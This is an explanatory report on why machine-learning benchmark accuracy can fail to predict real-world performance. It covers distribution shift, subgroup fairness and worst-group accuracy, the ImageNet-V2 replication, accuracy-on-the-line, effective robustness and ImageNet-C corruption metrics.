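# Why benchmark accuracy can fail to predict performance in deployment: generalisation, robustness and subgroup fairness

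## What a benchmark score measures and how deployment can differ

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare systems. They test every system on the same photographs, scans or questions, and a leaderboard reports each system's headline accuracy, the percentage of all the examples it got right. In deployment, a hospital, phone maker or public agency uses one of these systems on cases that nobody has labelled in advance with the correct answers.

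High benchmark accuracy does not guarantee good results in deployment. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the work of more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. But there is a good deal of evidence that the systems leading on a benchmark also lead elsewhere. Which outcome to expect depends on what the benchmark score estimates.

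### What the test set estimates

Most of the systems discussed here learn from examples. Developers collect inputs labelled with the right answers, such as skin photographs with a diagnosis, and split them at random into two sets. They use the larger one, the training set, to adjust the model until its answers match the labels. They hold back the other, the test set, until the end because a flexible model can overfit. It can fit the training examples so closely, including their chance quirks, that its error on them greatly understates its error on new examples.

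What the developers want to know is the expected error, meaning the chance that the model gets a new case wrong. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out that nobody can compute this directly, since it would take every possible patient. The test set stands in for them:

test accuracy = correct answers ÷ number of test examples ≈ P(f(x) = y)

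Here x is an input, y is its true label and f(x) is the model's answer. The probability P is taken over one distribution, meaning one source of cases with its own frequency for each kind of case.

Test accuracy is a good estimate of a model's accuracy on the distribution the test examples came from. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 test examples right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), a little under one percentage point, so its accuracy on the whole distribution very probably lies between 88% and 92%. Testing many models on the same examples weakens this guarantee. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the error for k models and n examples as roughly √(log k ÷ n) when developers choose the models without looking at the test set, and up to √(k ÷ n) when they keep adjusting new models in response to earlier scores. For a thousand models and ten thousand examples,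 ignoring constants, that is about 3 points against about 30. Real test sets have stayed more reliable than the second figure implies. The paper's explanation is that models resemble one another, so testing a thousand of them causes much less overfitting to the test set than testing a thousand unrelated models would.

These calculations rely on the independent-sampling assumption, which is that each test example and each future case comes independently from the same distribution as the training data. Such data are in-distribution (ID). Data from another source, such as a different hospital, camera or year, are out-of-distribution (OOD). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy on the Line* that a small test error certifies performance only on new samples from exactly the training distribution. A bigger test set reduces the sampling error but does not account for a change of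 source.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had blood samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking habits. A random split would have put students and patients in both the training and test sets, so held-out accuracy would have been near 100%. That score would have been useless for predicting how well the classifier could tell sick older men from healthy ones.

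Even when the source of the data doesn't change, "accuracy" can mean two things. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the fixed questions are only a sample of that universe. When the agency compared language models on a set of hard science questions, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, one model's lead on the benchmark may not extend to similar questions.

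*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% of which did worse on data from an outside source. Most of the losses were smaller than 0.1 in AUC, but nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost that much or more. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

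Outside medicine, results are more mixed. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, from wildlife cameras to satellite images, and found substantially lower accuracy out of distribution on each. But they chose datasets that showed this drop, so WILDS cannot show how common such drops are. They also list shifts they left out because performance barely fell, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations and sentiment classification of Yelp reviews across users and years.

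### Four ways the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. P(x) describes how common each input is, P(y) describes how common each label is, and P(y | x) describes which label belongs to a given input. Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), sorts shifts into types by which of these change and which stay the same.

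In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a model with a perfect rule would lose no accuracy. Real models learn a rule that fits the range of inputs in the training data, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that nothing guarantees the rule will hold outside that range. A standard remedy is to give more weight in training to the examples that are more likely in the new data. Weighting cannot supply examples of a group that is missing from the training data, such as women in the all-male heart-failure dataset that Dockès and colleagues use as an illustration.

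*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, while the typical look of each answer stays the same. Flu in winter will do as an example. The symptoms of flu are what they were in summer, but a larger share of the people who report to a doctor have it. Take a program that is right about 99% of people without flu and 80% of people with it. When 1% of patients have flu its accuracy is 98.8%; when 30% do, it is 93.3%. Neither the program nor the disease has changed. (At 1%, incidentally, a program that answered "no flu" to everybody would score 99% and top the leaderboard.)

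Sometimes the meaning of the labels changes, which is called *concept shift*. In one part of the United States "coke" means a brand, while in another it may mean any soft drink. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over the years, and two health centres may grade the same scan on slightly different scales. In Michel's example from filtering abusive comments, a word such as "queer" may be an insult or a self-description depending on who wrote it, which the text alone doesn't show. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except recalibrating the labels or relabelling the data.

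Last, the *mix of subgroups* can change while each group stays the same. Text collections often unintentionally contain several dialects, such as American and British English. If a firm trains a review-sorting program mostly on reviews from American customers and then opens in Britain, only the proportions of the two dialects change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) calls this demographic shift when the groups are defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex or ethnicity.

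In practice, these types seldom occur alone, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that they occur together more often than not. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate-cancer model developed with a high-resolution research scanner and mostly younger patients, then sold to buyers with ordinary scanners and older patients. Image quality and anatomy change at the same time. Worse, a model trained on such data may learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk, a problem known as a shortcut.

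No one can promise that a system will withstand every distribution shift. For example, if every label flipped while the inputs stayed the same, inspecting the inputs could not reveal the change. A claim that a system withstands distribution shift therefore means little unless its developer specifies which kind of shift the claim covers.

### Three questions the average leaves open

For deployment, generalisation means staying accurate on data from a new place, time or population. Measuring this requires a second test set from such a setting. The word is also used in textbooks for doing well on held-out data from the same source, which is easier.

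A model is robust if it stays accurate when an input is blurred, noisy, misspelt or reworded without changing the right answer. Random noise arises independently of the model, whereas an adversarial input is altered deliberately to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, distinguish average-case performance, which is accuracy averaged over corruptions in rough proportion to how often they occur, from worst-case performance, which is the lowest accuracy that any sufficiently small change can cause. A model may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Some writers, Michel among them, also use "robust" to cover shifts between sources and groups.

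Subgroup fairness means similar error rates across groups of people, though other definitions, such as equal rates of favourable decisions, can conflict with this one. To check for similar error rates, an evaluator has to report the score separately for each group, which is known as disaggregated evaluation. The usual summary is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group with the lowest score. This does not quite measure equality, because a less even model can have higher worst-group accuracy. For example, a model that scores 98% on one group and 90% on another is less even than one that scores 85% on both, but it is more accurate for both groups.

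### How the mix of groups decides the average

Since accuracy is an average over cases, it is also an average over groups of cases:

overall accuracy = sum over groups of (group share × group accuracy)

Overall accuracy depends on the model's accuracy on each group and on each group's share of the cases, which is set by whoever assembled the test set or, in deployment, by who turns up. Suppose model A scores 98% on group 1 and 70% on group 2, while model B scores 94% on both. If 90% of cases come from group 1, A's overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2%, which is higher than B's 94%.

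| Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 95.2% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% | 94% |
| 10% | 90% | 72.8% | 94% |

The two models are equally accurate when group 1 makes up six sevenths of the cases, about 86%, and A is more accurate above that share. A benchmark with a 90/10 mix is only just above it, which a buyer could not tell from the headline figures of 95.2% and 94%.

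In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A model with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A second model, trained to minimise the loss on the worst group and with stronger measures against overfitting, reached 96.6% and 84.6%. The first model is 0.7 points more accurate on average but almost 25 points less accurate on the worst group, so it is the wrong choice for anyone whose cases come mainly from that group.

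Worst-group accuracy is worth reporting beside the average because it sets a lower limit on overall accuracy when the mix of groups changes. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so with any mix of these groups it will be at least 70% for A and 94% for B. This holds only if the distribution of data within each group stays the same, as *ProME* (2026) and others assume when they define this kind of shift. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which bird species made up the minority group, worst-group accuracy dropped by about 35% for one training method that had done very well on the original photographs. The limit also doesn't apply to groups that nobody thought to separate.

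### Level and rank

A benchmark can support a claim about a model's level of accuracy, such as that model A will be right about 95% of the time, or about its rank, such as that A is better than B. Choosing between two systems requires knowing their rank, and judging whether either is good enough to use requires knowing its level.

When the mix changes from 90/10 to even, A's benchmark score no longer predicts its accuracy or its rank. A loses 11.2 points, and it also loses its lead because B's score does not fall by the same amount. If both models had dropped equally, both scores would have been wrong but the order would have held. The order is safe from any change of mix in one case, when a model is ahead on every group and therefore on every weighted average of them. Disaggregated scores show whether the leading model meets this condition, which A does not.

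Theory guarantees less about shifts in general. The classical result that Miller and colleagues quote shows only that a model's accuracy on two distributions can differ by no more than some measure of the distance between them. If that distance is ten points and two models are one point apart on the first distribution, either could score higher on the second. In practice, rankings have been more stable than this result guarantees. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites the best-known example, a rebuilt ImageNet test set on which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but the order of the models hardly changed. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt even calls rankings, rather than the scores themselves, the main scientific product of benchmarks. But Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language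 models. Some have trained on more material resembling the test than others, and on benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models.

This report covers the following cases because in each one somebody measured what the headline figure left out. The ImageNet case tests the mildest form of generalisation, using new photographs collected by the original method, and tests robustness using blurred or noisy versions of ImageNet images. Tumour detection tests generalisation to an unfamiliar hospital. Face analysis and speech recognition test subgroup fairness. Chest X-rays test both fairness and generalisation, because the question is whether a model that is fair at one hospital remains fair at the next. The evidence on hospital risk scores comes from software in use, with a sepsis alarm testing generalisation and a care-management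 algorithm testing fairness. Health chatbots test whether accuracy on medical questions carries over when members of the public ask the questions. The language models of 2026 test robustness across repeated and reworded questions, and generalisation from exam-style problems to real work.

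## ImageNet tested again: accuracy fell but the ranking held

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, many from the photo-sharing site Flickr, in a thousand classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". Researchers competed to classify its images accurately throughout the 2010s, and often tried ideas first on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. By 2019 they had been tuning models against the same two test sets for almost ten years. If the tuning had fitted the models to those particular test images, their scores would overstate how well they classified other images.

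### Building the test sets a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They wanted new images that differed from the old ones only by chance, so they returned to the original sources. They drew the CIFAR-10 images from a larger collection called Tiny Images and the ImageNet images from Flickr. From Flickr they took only pictures uploaded in roughly the same years as the originals, because the appearance of objects such as cars and mobile phones has changed over time.

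Many search results do not show the thing searched for, so people have to sort them. Two of the researchers did this for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, as the original ImageNet team had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the name and definition of a class, and ticked the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its *selection frequency*. An image that almost everyone ticks is usually a clear example of its class.

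The grids also contained images from the old test set, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for those too. They then chose ten new images per class to match the old images' distribution of selection frequencies. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would as well. The new ImageNet test set, known as ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000.

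Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of Recht and colleagues' ImageNet results, from the most accurate model down to a method that predates deep learning.

| Model | Old test set | ImageNet-V2 | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
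| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The drop is easier to judge on a more lenient score, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses. The best model of 2018 scored 96% on the original test and 90% on the new one. Winners of the ImageNet competition scored 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equalled about five years of progress.

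The order of the models barely changed, and a straight line describes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was 10 points better than another on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, each point of difference on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one. But the ranking is stable only for models that differ by several points. PNASNet and NASNet were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied on the new one, where each score has a margin of error of about a point. Neither result helps much in choosing between them.

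### Why the scores fell

The scores could have fallen because of chance in drawing the new images, overfitting to the old ones, or a real difference between the two sets. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about a point either way, which is too little to explain the drop.

When the test images changed, later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones on ImageNet and much less on CIFAR-10, where the best model dropped 2.9 points and one of the oldest methods dropped 12.5. Overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the original test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause, though they could not rule out a form of it that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

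The remaining possible cause was the choice of images. To see how much it mattered, the team drew two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates. They checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
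| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

So a decision about sorting, which most users of a benchmark never hear of, changed the average score by 14 points. That is about the gap between the worst and best of the convolutional networks (then the standard design for image models) that came after AlexNet.

The old test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure ImageNet-V2 was, if anything, slightly easier. Even so, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 was 12 points lower.

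Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the gap to noise in the selection frequencies. They illustrate the problem with a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of ordinary coins. If every coin is tossed ten times, about one ordinary coin in a thousand will show ten heads. Someone who picks out those ordinary coins as a match for the trick ones will discover the mistake only by tossing them again.

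When ten workers judge a photograph, the number who tick it depends partly on luck. Many of the Flickr candidates were mediocre, and some of these got more ticks than their clarity warranted. The old ImageNet pictures had already been selected once, so a high count for one of them was more likely to be accurate. When the team paired new and old pictures with equal counts, the new ones were on average less clear than their counts suggested.

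To test this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image. The old test set averaged 85.2% and ImageNet-V2 80.7%, reversing the original order. They also reran the matching on the original team's data, using five workers' votes per image instead of ten. If noise was the cause, fewer votes should widen the gap, and it grew from 12 points to 14. This second check is more convincing because it does not depend on how the new workers behaved.

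They then estimated how the models would have scored if the new images had been as clear as the old ones. Reweighting the images by the 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes are noisy, so they also modelled the remaining noise statistically, which cut the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Some of that may still be bias, since some workers tick images more readily than others. The rest could be overfitting or a real difference between the sets.

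The correction also lowered the slope of the line to 1.01 ± 0.09. The original evidence against overfitting was that later models gained more than one point of accuracy on the new images for each point on the old. That is no longer clear, but they still gained about one point for each point, and serious overfitting would have made the gain smaller.

The bias explains the drop in accuracy, but the drop still matters to anyone about to use such a model. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that are slightly less typical of their class than the old ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the new photographs about as well as the old ones. The models were less accurate on the new photographs, and in deployment nobody removes the less typical images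 before a model has to classify them.

### Accuracy on the line

The linear relationship between old and new accuracy might have been specific to rebuilt test sets, so Miller and colleagues looked for it elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, varying the design, size and training method. They tested every model on held-out images from the first dataset (in-distribution, or ID) and on images from the second (out-of-distribution, or OOD), then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

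They rescaled both axes with the *probit* transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% covers about the same distance as going from 50% to 84%. Probit values have no upper limit, so a sloping line can stay straight, whereas one through ordinary percentages must eventually bend or pass 100%.

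On these axes the points often fall very close to a line. R² in the table is the share of variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, and an R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | New test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
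| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite result matters most for deployment, because any system in use will meet data from later years than it was trained on. The linear relationship is much looser for wildlife camera images, poor for some kinds of artificial noise, and absent for tumour slides from an unfamiliar hospital.

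Where there is a line, moving a model off it is surprisingly hard. Miller and colleagues varied the size of the models, the optimisation method and the strength of the measures against overfitting. They tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. They also included methods much older than deep learning, such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. All of these changes only moved models along the line.

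Why should this happen? Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they present as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. If difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's average accuracy is

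accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1) )

The probit transform removes the outer Φ and leaves (s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill. This holds for both test sets, so the two probit accuracies are also linear in each other. If σ is 1 in both sets and the new images are half a unit harder, a classifier with 80% accuracy on the old images gets about 69% on the new ones, a drop close to the one seen on ImageNet-V2.

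The important assumption is that one number describes a classifier's skill, so the same images are hard for all classifiers. If some classifiers rely on a feature that is missing from the new data and others do not, they can have equal in-distribution accuracy but very different out-of-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues derive a linear relationship differently. They prove that for simple linear classifiers on normally distributed data, probit accuracies before and after a shift are nearly proportional if the classes move in a random direction independent of the classifiers. The deviation from proportionality shrinks as the number of dimensions in the data grows. The proof also suggests that a model could depart from the line by training on extra data that contain information about the shift.

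### Getting above the line

A more accurate model usually does better on new data simply because it is more accurate. Taori and colleagues wanted to separate this from robustness, by which they mean robustness to any distribution shift and not only to degraded inputs. They define *effective robustness* as

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. They illustrate the need for it with two imaginary models, called C and D here. The ImageNet-V2 line from above, extended slightly to reach 90%, supplies the predictions.

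| | Old test | New test | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Model D | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

D is still the better choice for the new images because it scores one point higher. But C has a property that D lacks, and if its developers could raise its in-distribution accuracy without losing that property, C would overtake D.

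A technique can also raise a model's effective robustness while making it less accurate on shifted data. On one set of video frames, models trained on images altered to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same networks with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in OOD accuracy that a technique causes, and a useful technique improves both measures.

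"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used techniques meant to make them more robust. On ImageNet-V2 and other newly collected photographs, these techniques gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's ImageNet score would predict. Only training on much more data helped, and not reliably. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another, trained on the same collection, scored slightly below its predicted accuracy.

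A year later, OpenAI's CLIP did much better. It learns by matching images with text from the internet, and it can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted photographs. The paper suggests this is because a model that never trained on ImageNet cannot exploit patterns peculiar to it.

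Later work supports a version of this. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the gain to the variety of the training images rather than the use of language. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that models trained with CLIP's method were robust when trained on other large collections but not when trained on captioned ImageNet pictures. Further training on ImageNet reduced the advantage.

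*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had better relative robustness than standard models on every set of natural photographs it tested except ImageNet-V2. On ImageNet-V2, the CLIP models were above the line but no more accurate than the standard models.

Among models trained on the same data, the one with the higher ImageNet score will very probably also do better on new photographs. But the order can reverse when a CLIP model is compared with a network trained only on ImageNet.

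### Estimating accuracy without labels

To draw the line that predicts a model's accuracy on their own data, a buyer needs labelled examples from the new setting, and with those they could measure accuracy directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to predict neural networks' accuracy without those labels.

The *agreement* of two models is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer, right or wrong. Measuring it requires no labels. Baek and colleagues plotted ID agreement against OOD agreement for many pairs of networks, again on probit axes. Wherever ID and OOD accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

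In the simplest version of the estimate, the buyer runs several networks on labelled ID data and unlabelled data from the new setting, then fits a line relating how often each pair agrees on the two datasets. The buyer then uses that line to predict the chosen network's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a probit value of 0.842, and 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, which corresponds to 70.7%. The true accuracy line gives 68.7%, so the estimate is two points too high. Baek and colleagues report average errors of two points or less for their method on datasets where agreement follows a line.

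The agreement plot also shows when the method is unsafe. For tumour slides from a new hospital, the R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. For wildlife cameras, the values were 0.74 and 0.42. A buyer who sees scattered agreement has reason to think ID accuracy is also a poor guide, and should pay for labels.

The estimate is also wrong for older methods such as random forests, which lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks but follow a different agreement line. Even for neural networks, the match between the accuracy and agreement lines has been observed, but no theory guarantees it. Networks that make the same mistakes agree with one another, so their agreement doesn't reveal those mistakes.

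Shared mistakes are a particular concern for foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks with a little further training (fine-tuning). Copies adapted from the same starting point may be too alike for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) used image and language tasks to test ways of making the copies differ. With a single foundation model, the only reliable way was to start each copy with a different random final layer, the part that turns the model's internal features into an answer. The method could also work with a set of several foundation models originally trained on different data.

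### Hardt's defence of rankings

These results are the best evidence for those who defend benchmarks. ImageNet's ranking of models held on new photographs even after a decade of heavy reuse, which statistics textbooks warn against. Moritz Hardt has built the fullest defence of benchmarks on this finding. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, he accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks but attributes their success to consistent rankings. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, which in turn matches their order on many other datasets.

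The most demanding test that Hardt describes uses ImageNot, a dataset full of noisy web material that is as large as ImageNet but was made to differ from it as much as possible in other ways. Researchers trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This strongly supports using a benchmark to choose between designs, but the support is weaker for using one to choose a finished model, because a buyer normally cannot retrain the model on their own data first.

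Koyejo accepts the ImageNet evidence but calls it "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks". A new and slightly harder set of photographs is only one kind of change. Koyejo also argues that a research team that follows a misleading ranking wastes some of its own work, while a misleading score that gets a system approved harms people who had no say in the measurement.

By 2026 Hardt's defence of benchmarks was heavily qualified. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) sums up his view as that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". One reason is that language models, unlike the ImageNet models, are not all trained on the same data. Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has prepared better.

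Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so if there are no ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about roughly one pair of models in four. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only slightly more, with an average of 0.55 among mathematics benchmarks.

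They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training examples before testing it, so that all the models had the same preparation. The average τ rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks ranked about one in eight pairs of models in opposite orders. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and for mathematics τ rose to 0.84. Much of the disagreement had come from unequal preparation rather than lasting differences in what the models could learn to do.

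This comparison is across different tasks, so it is a harsher test than new photographs of the same thousand classes. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and some were as old as GPT-2. Still, for anyone who plans to fine-tune a model before using it, the result restores much of the stability that Hardt values. For models that will be used without fine-tuning, the relevant figure is 0.52, and Zhang and colleagues recommend testing those models directly.

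Language models may still show the ImageNet pattern on a single task. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from earlier evidence that language models with better in-domain scores also tend to do better on data from elsewhere. Results on two OOD test sets can therefore agree only because both reflect in-domain skill. The paper removes the effect of in-domain accuracy before comparing the results, much as effective robustness does for image models. A developer who claims that a language model generalises unusually well needs to make the same adjustment on more than one new dataset.

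## Blurred, noisy and compressed images

The photographs in ImageNet-V2 were new but clear, while cameras in use also produce dark, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure how much accuracy models lose on such pictures. They digitally degraded the original ImageNet test photographs in 15 ways and kept the labels.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
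|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, time of day |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging or compressing a file |

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to devastating, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test set. Developers may train on other distortions but are asked not to train on these. Earlier studies had found that training a network on one kind of blur often does not improve its performance on another, so training on the test corruptions would make a model look more robust than it is.

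### Mean and relative corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that serves as the yardstick, gets 88.6% of pictures wrong under Gaussian noise and 56.5% wrong when the brightness changes, averaged over the five severities. To put corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the share of pictures the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

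CE(c) = sum over s of E(s, c) ÷ sum over s of AlexNet's E(s, c)

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE over all the corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better.

A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate on clean pictures. The *relative* corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = sum over s of [E(s, c) − E(clean)] ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

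A hypothetical model gets 24% of clean images wrong. Under Gaussian noise, its error rates at the five severities are 40%, 55%, 75%, 92% and 98%, an average of 72%. The table adds two more corruptions and uses AlexNet's real averages.

| | Gaussian noise | Fog | JPEG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error (43.5% when clean) | 88.6% | 81.9% | 60.7% | |
| Invented model's error (24% when clean) | 72% | 58% | 48% | |
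| **Corruption error** | 81.3 | 70.8 | 79.1 | **77.1** |
| Errors added, AlexNet | 45.1 | 38.4 | 17.2 | |
| Errors added, invented model | 48 | 34 | 24 | |
| **Relative corruption error** | 106.4 | 88.5 | 139.5 | **111.5** |

The invented model is more accurate than AlexNet on every kind of damaged image, so its mCE is well below 100. But it loses more accuracy than AlexNet when images are noisy or compressed, and its relative score is worse than AlexNet's.

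The relative score somewhat penalises accurate models. If a corruption were so severe that both networks got everything wrong, AlexNet's error would rise by 56.5 points and the invented model's would rise by 76, because the invented model had more accuracy to lose. Effective robustness avoids this problem by comparing a model with the trend for other models. Both corruption averages also give frost the same weight as JPEG compression, so someone fitting a camera inside a warehouse would do better to look at the scores for individual corruptions.

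### More accurate networks in 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, now several generations old, were these:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

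Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by about a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly, so almost all of the improvement on damaged pictures came from higher overall accuracy. ResNet-50 still got about 71% of noisy pictures wrong, three times its error on clean ones. DenseNet and ResNeXt, newer designs that combine more of the features computed inside the network, improved both mCE and relative mCE, and larger versions improved them further.

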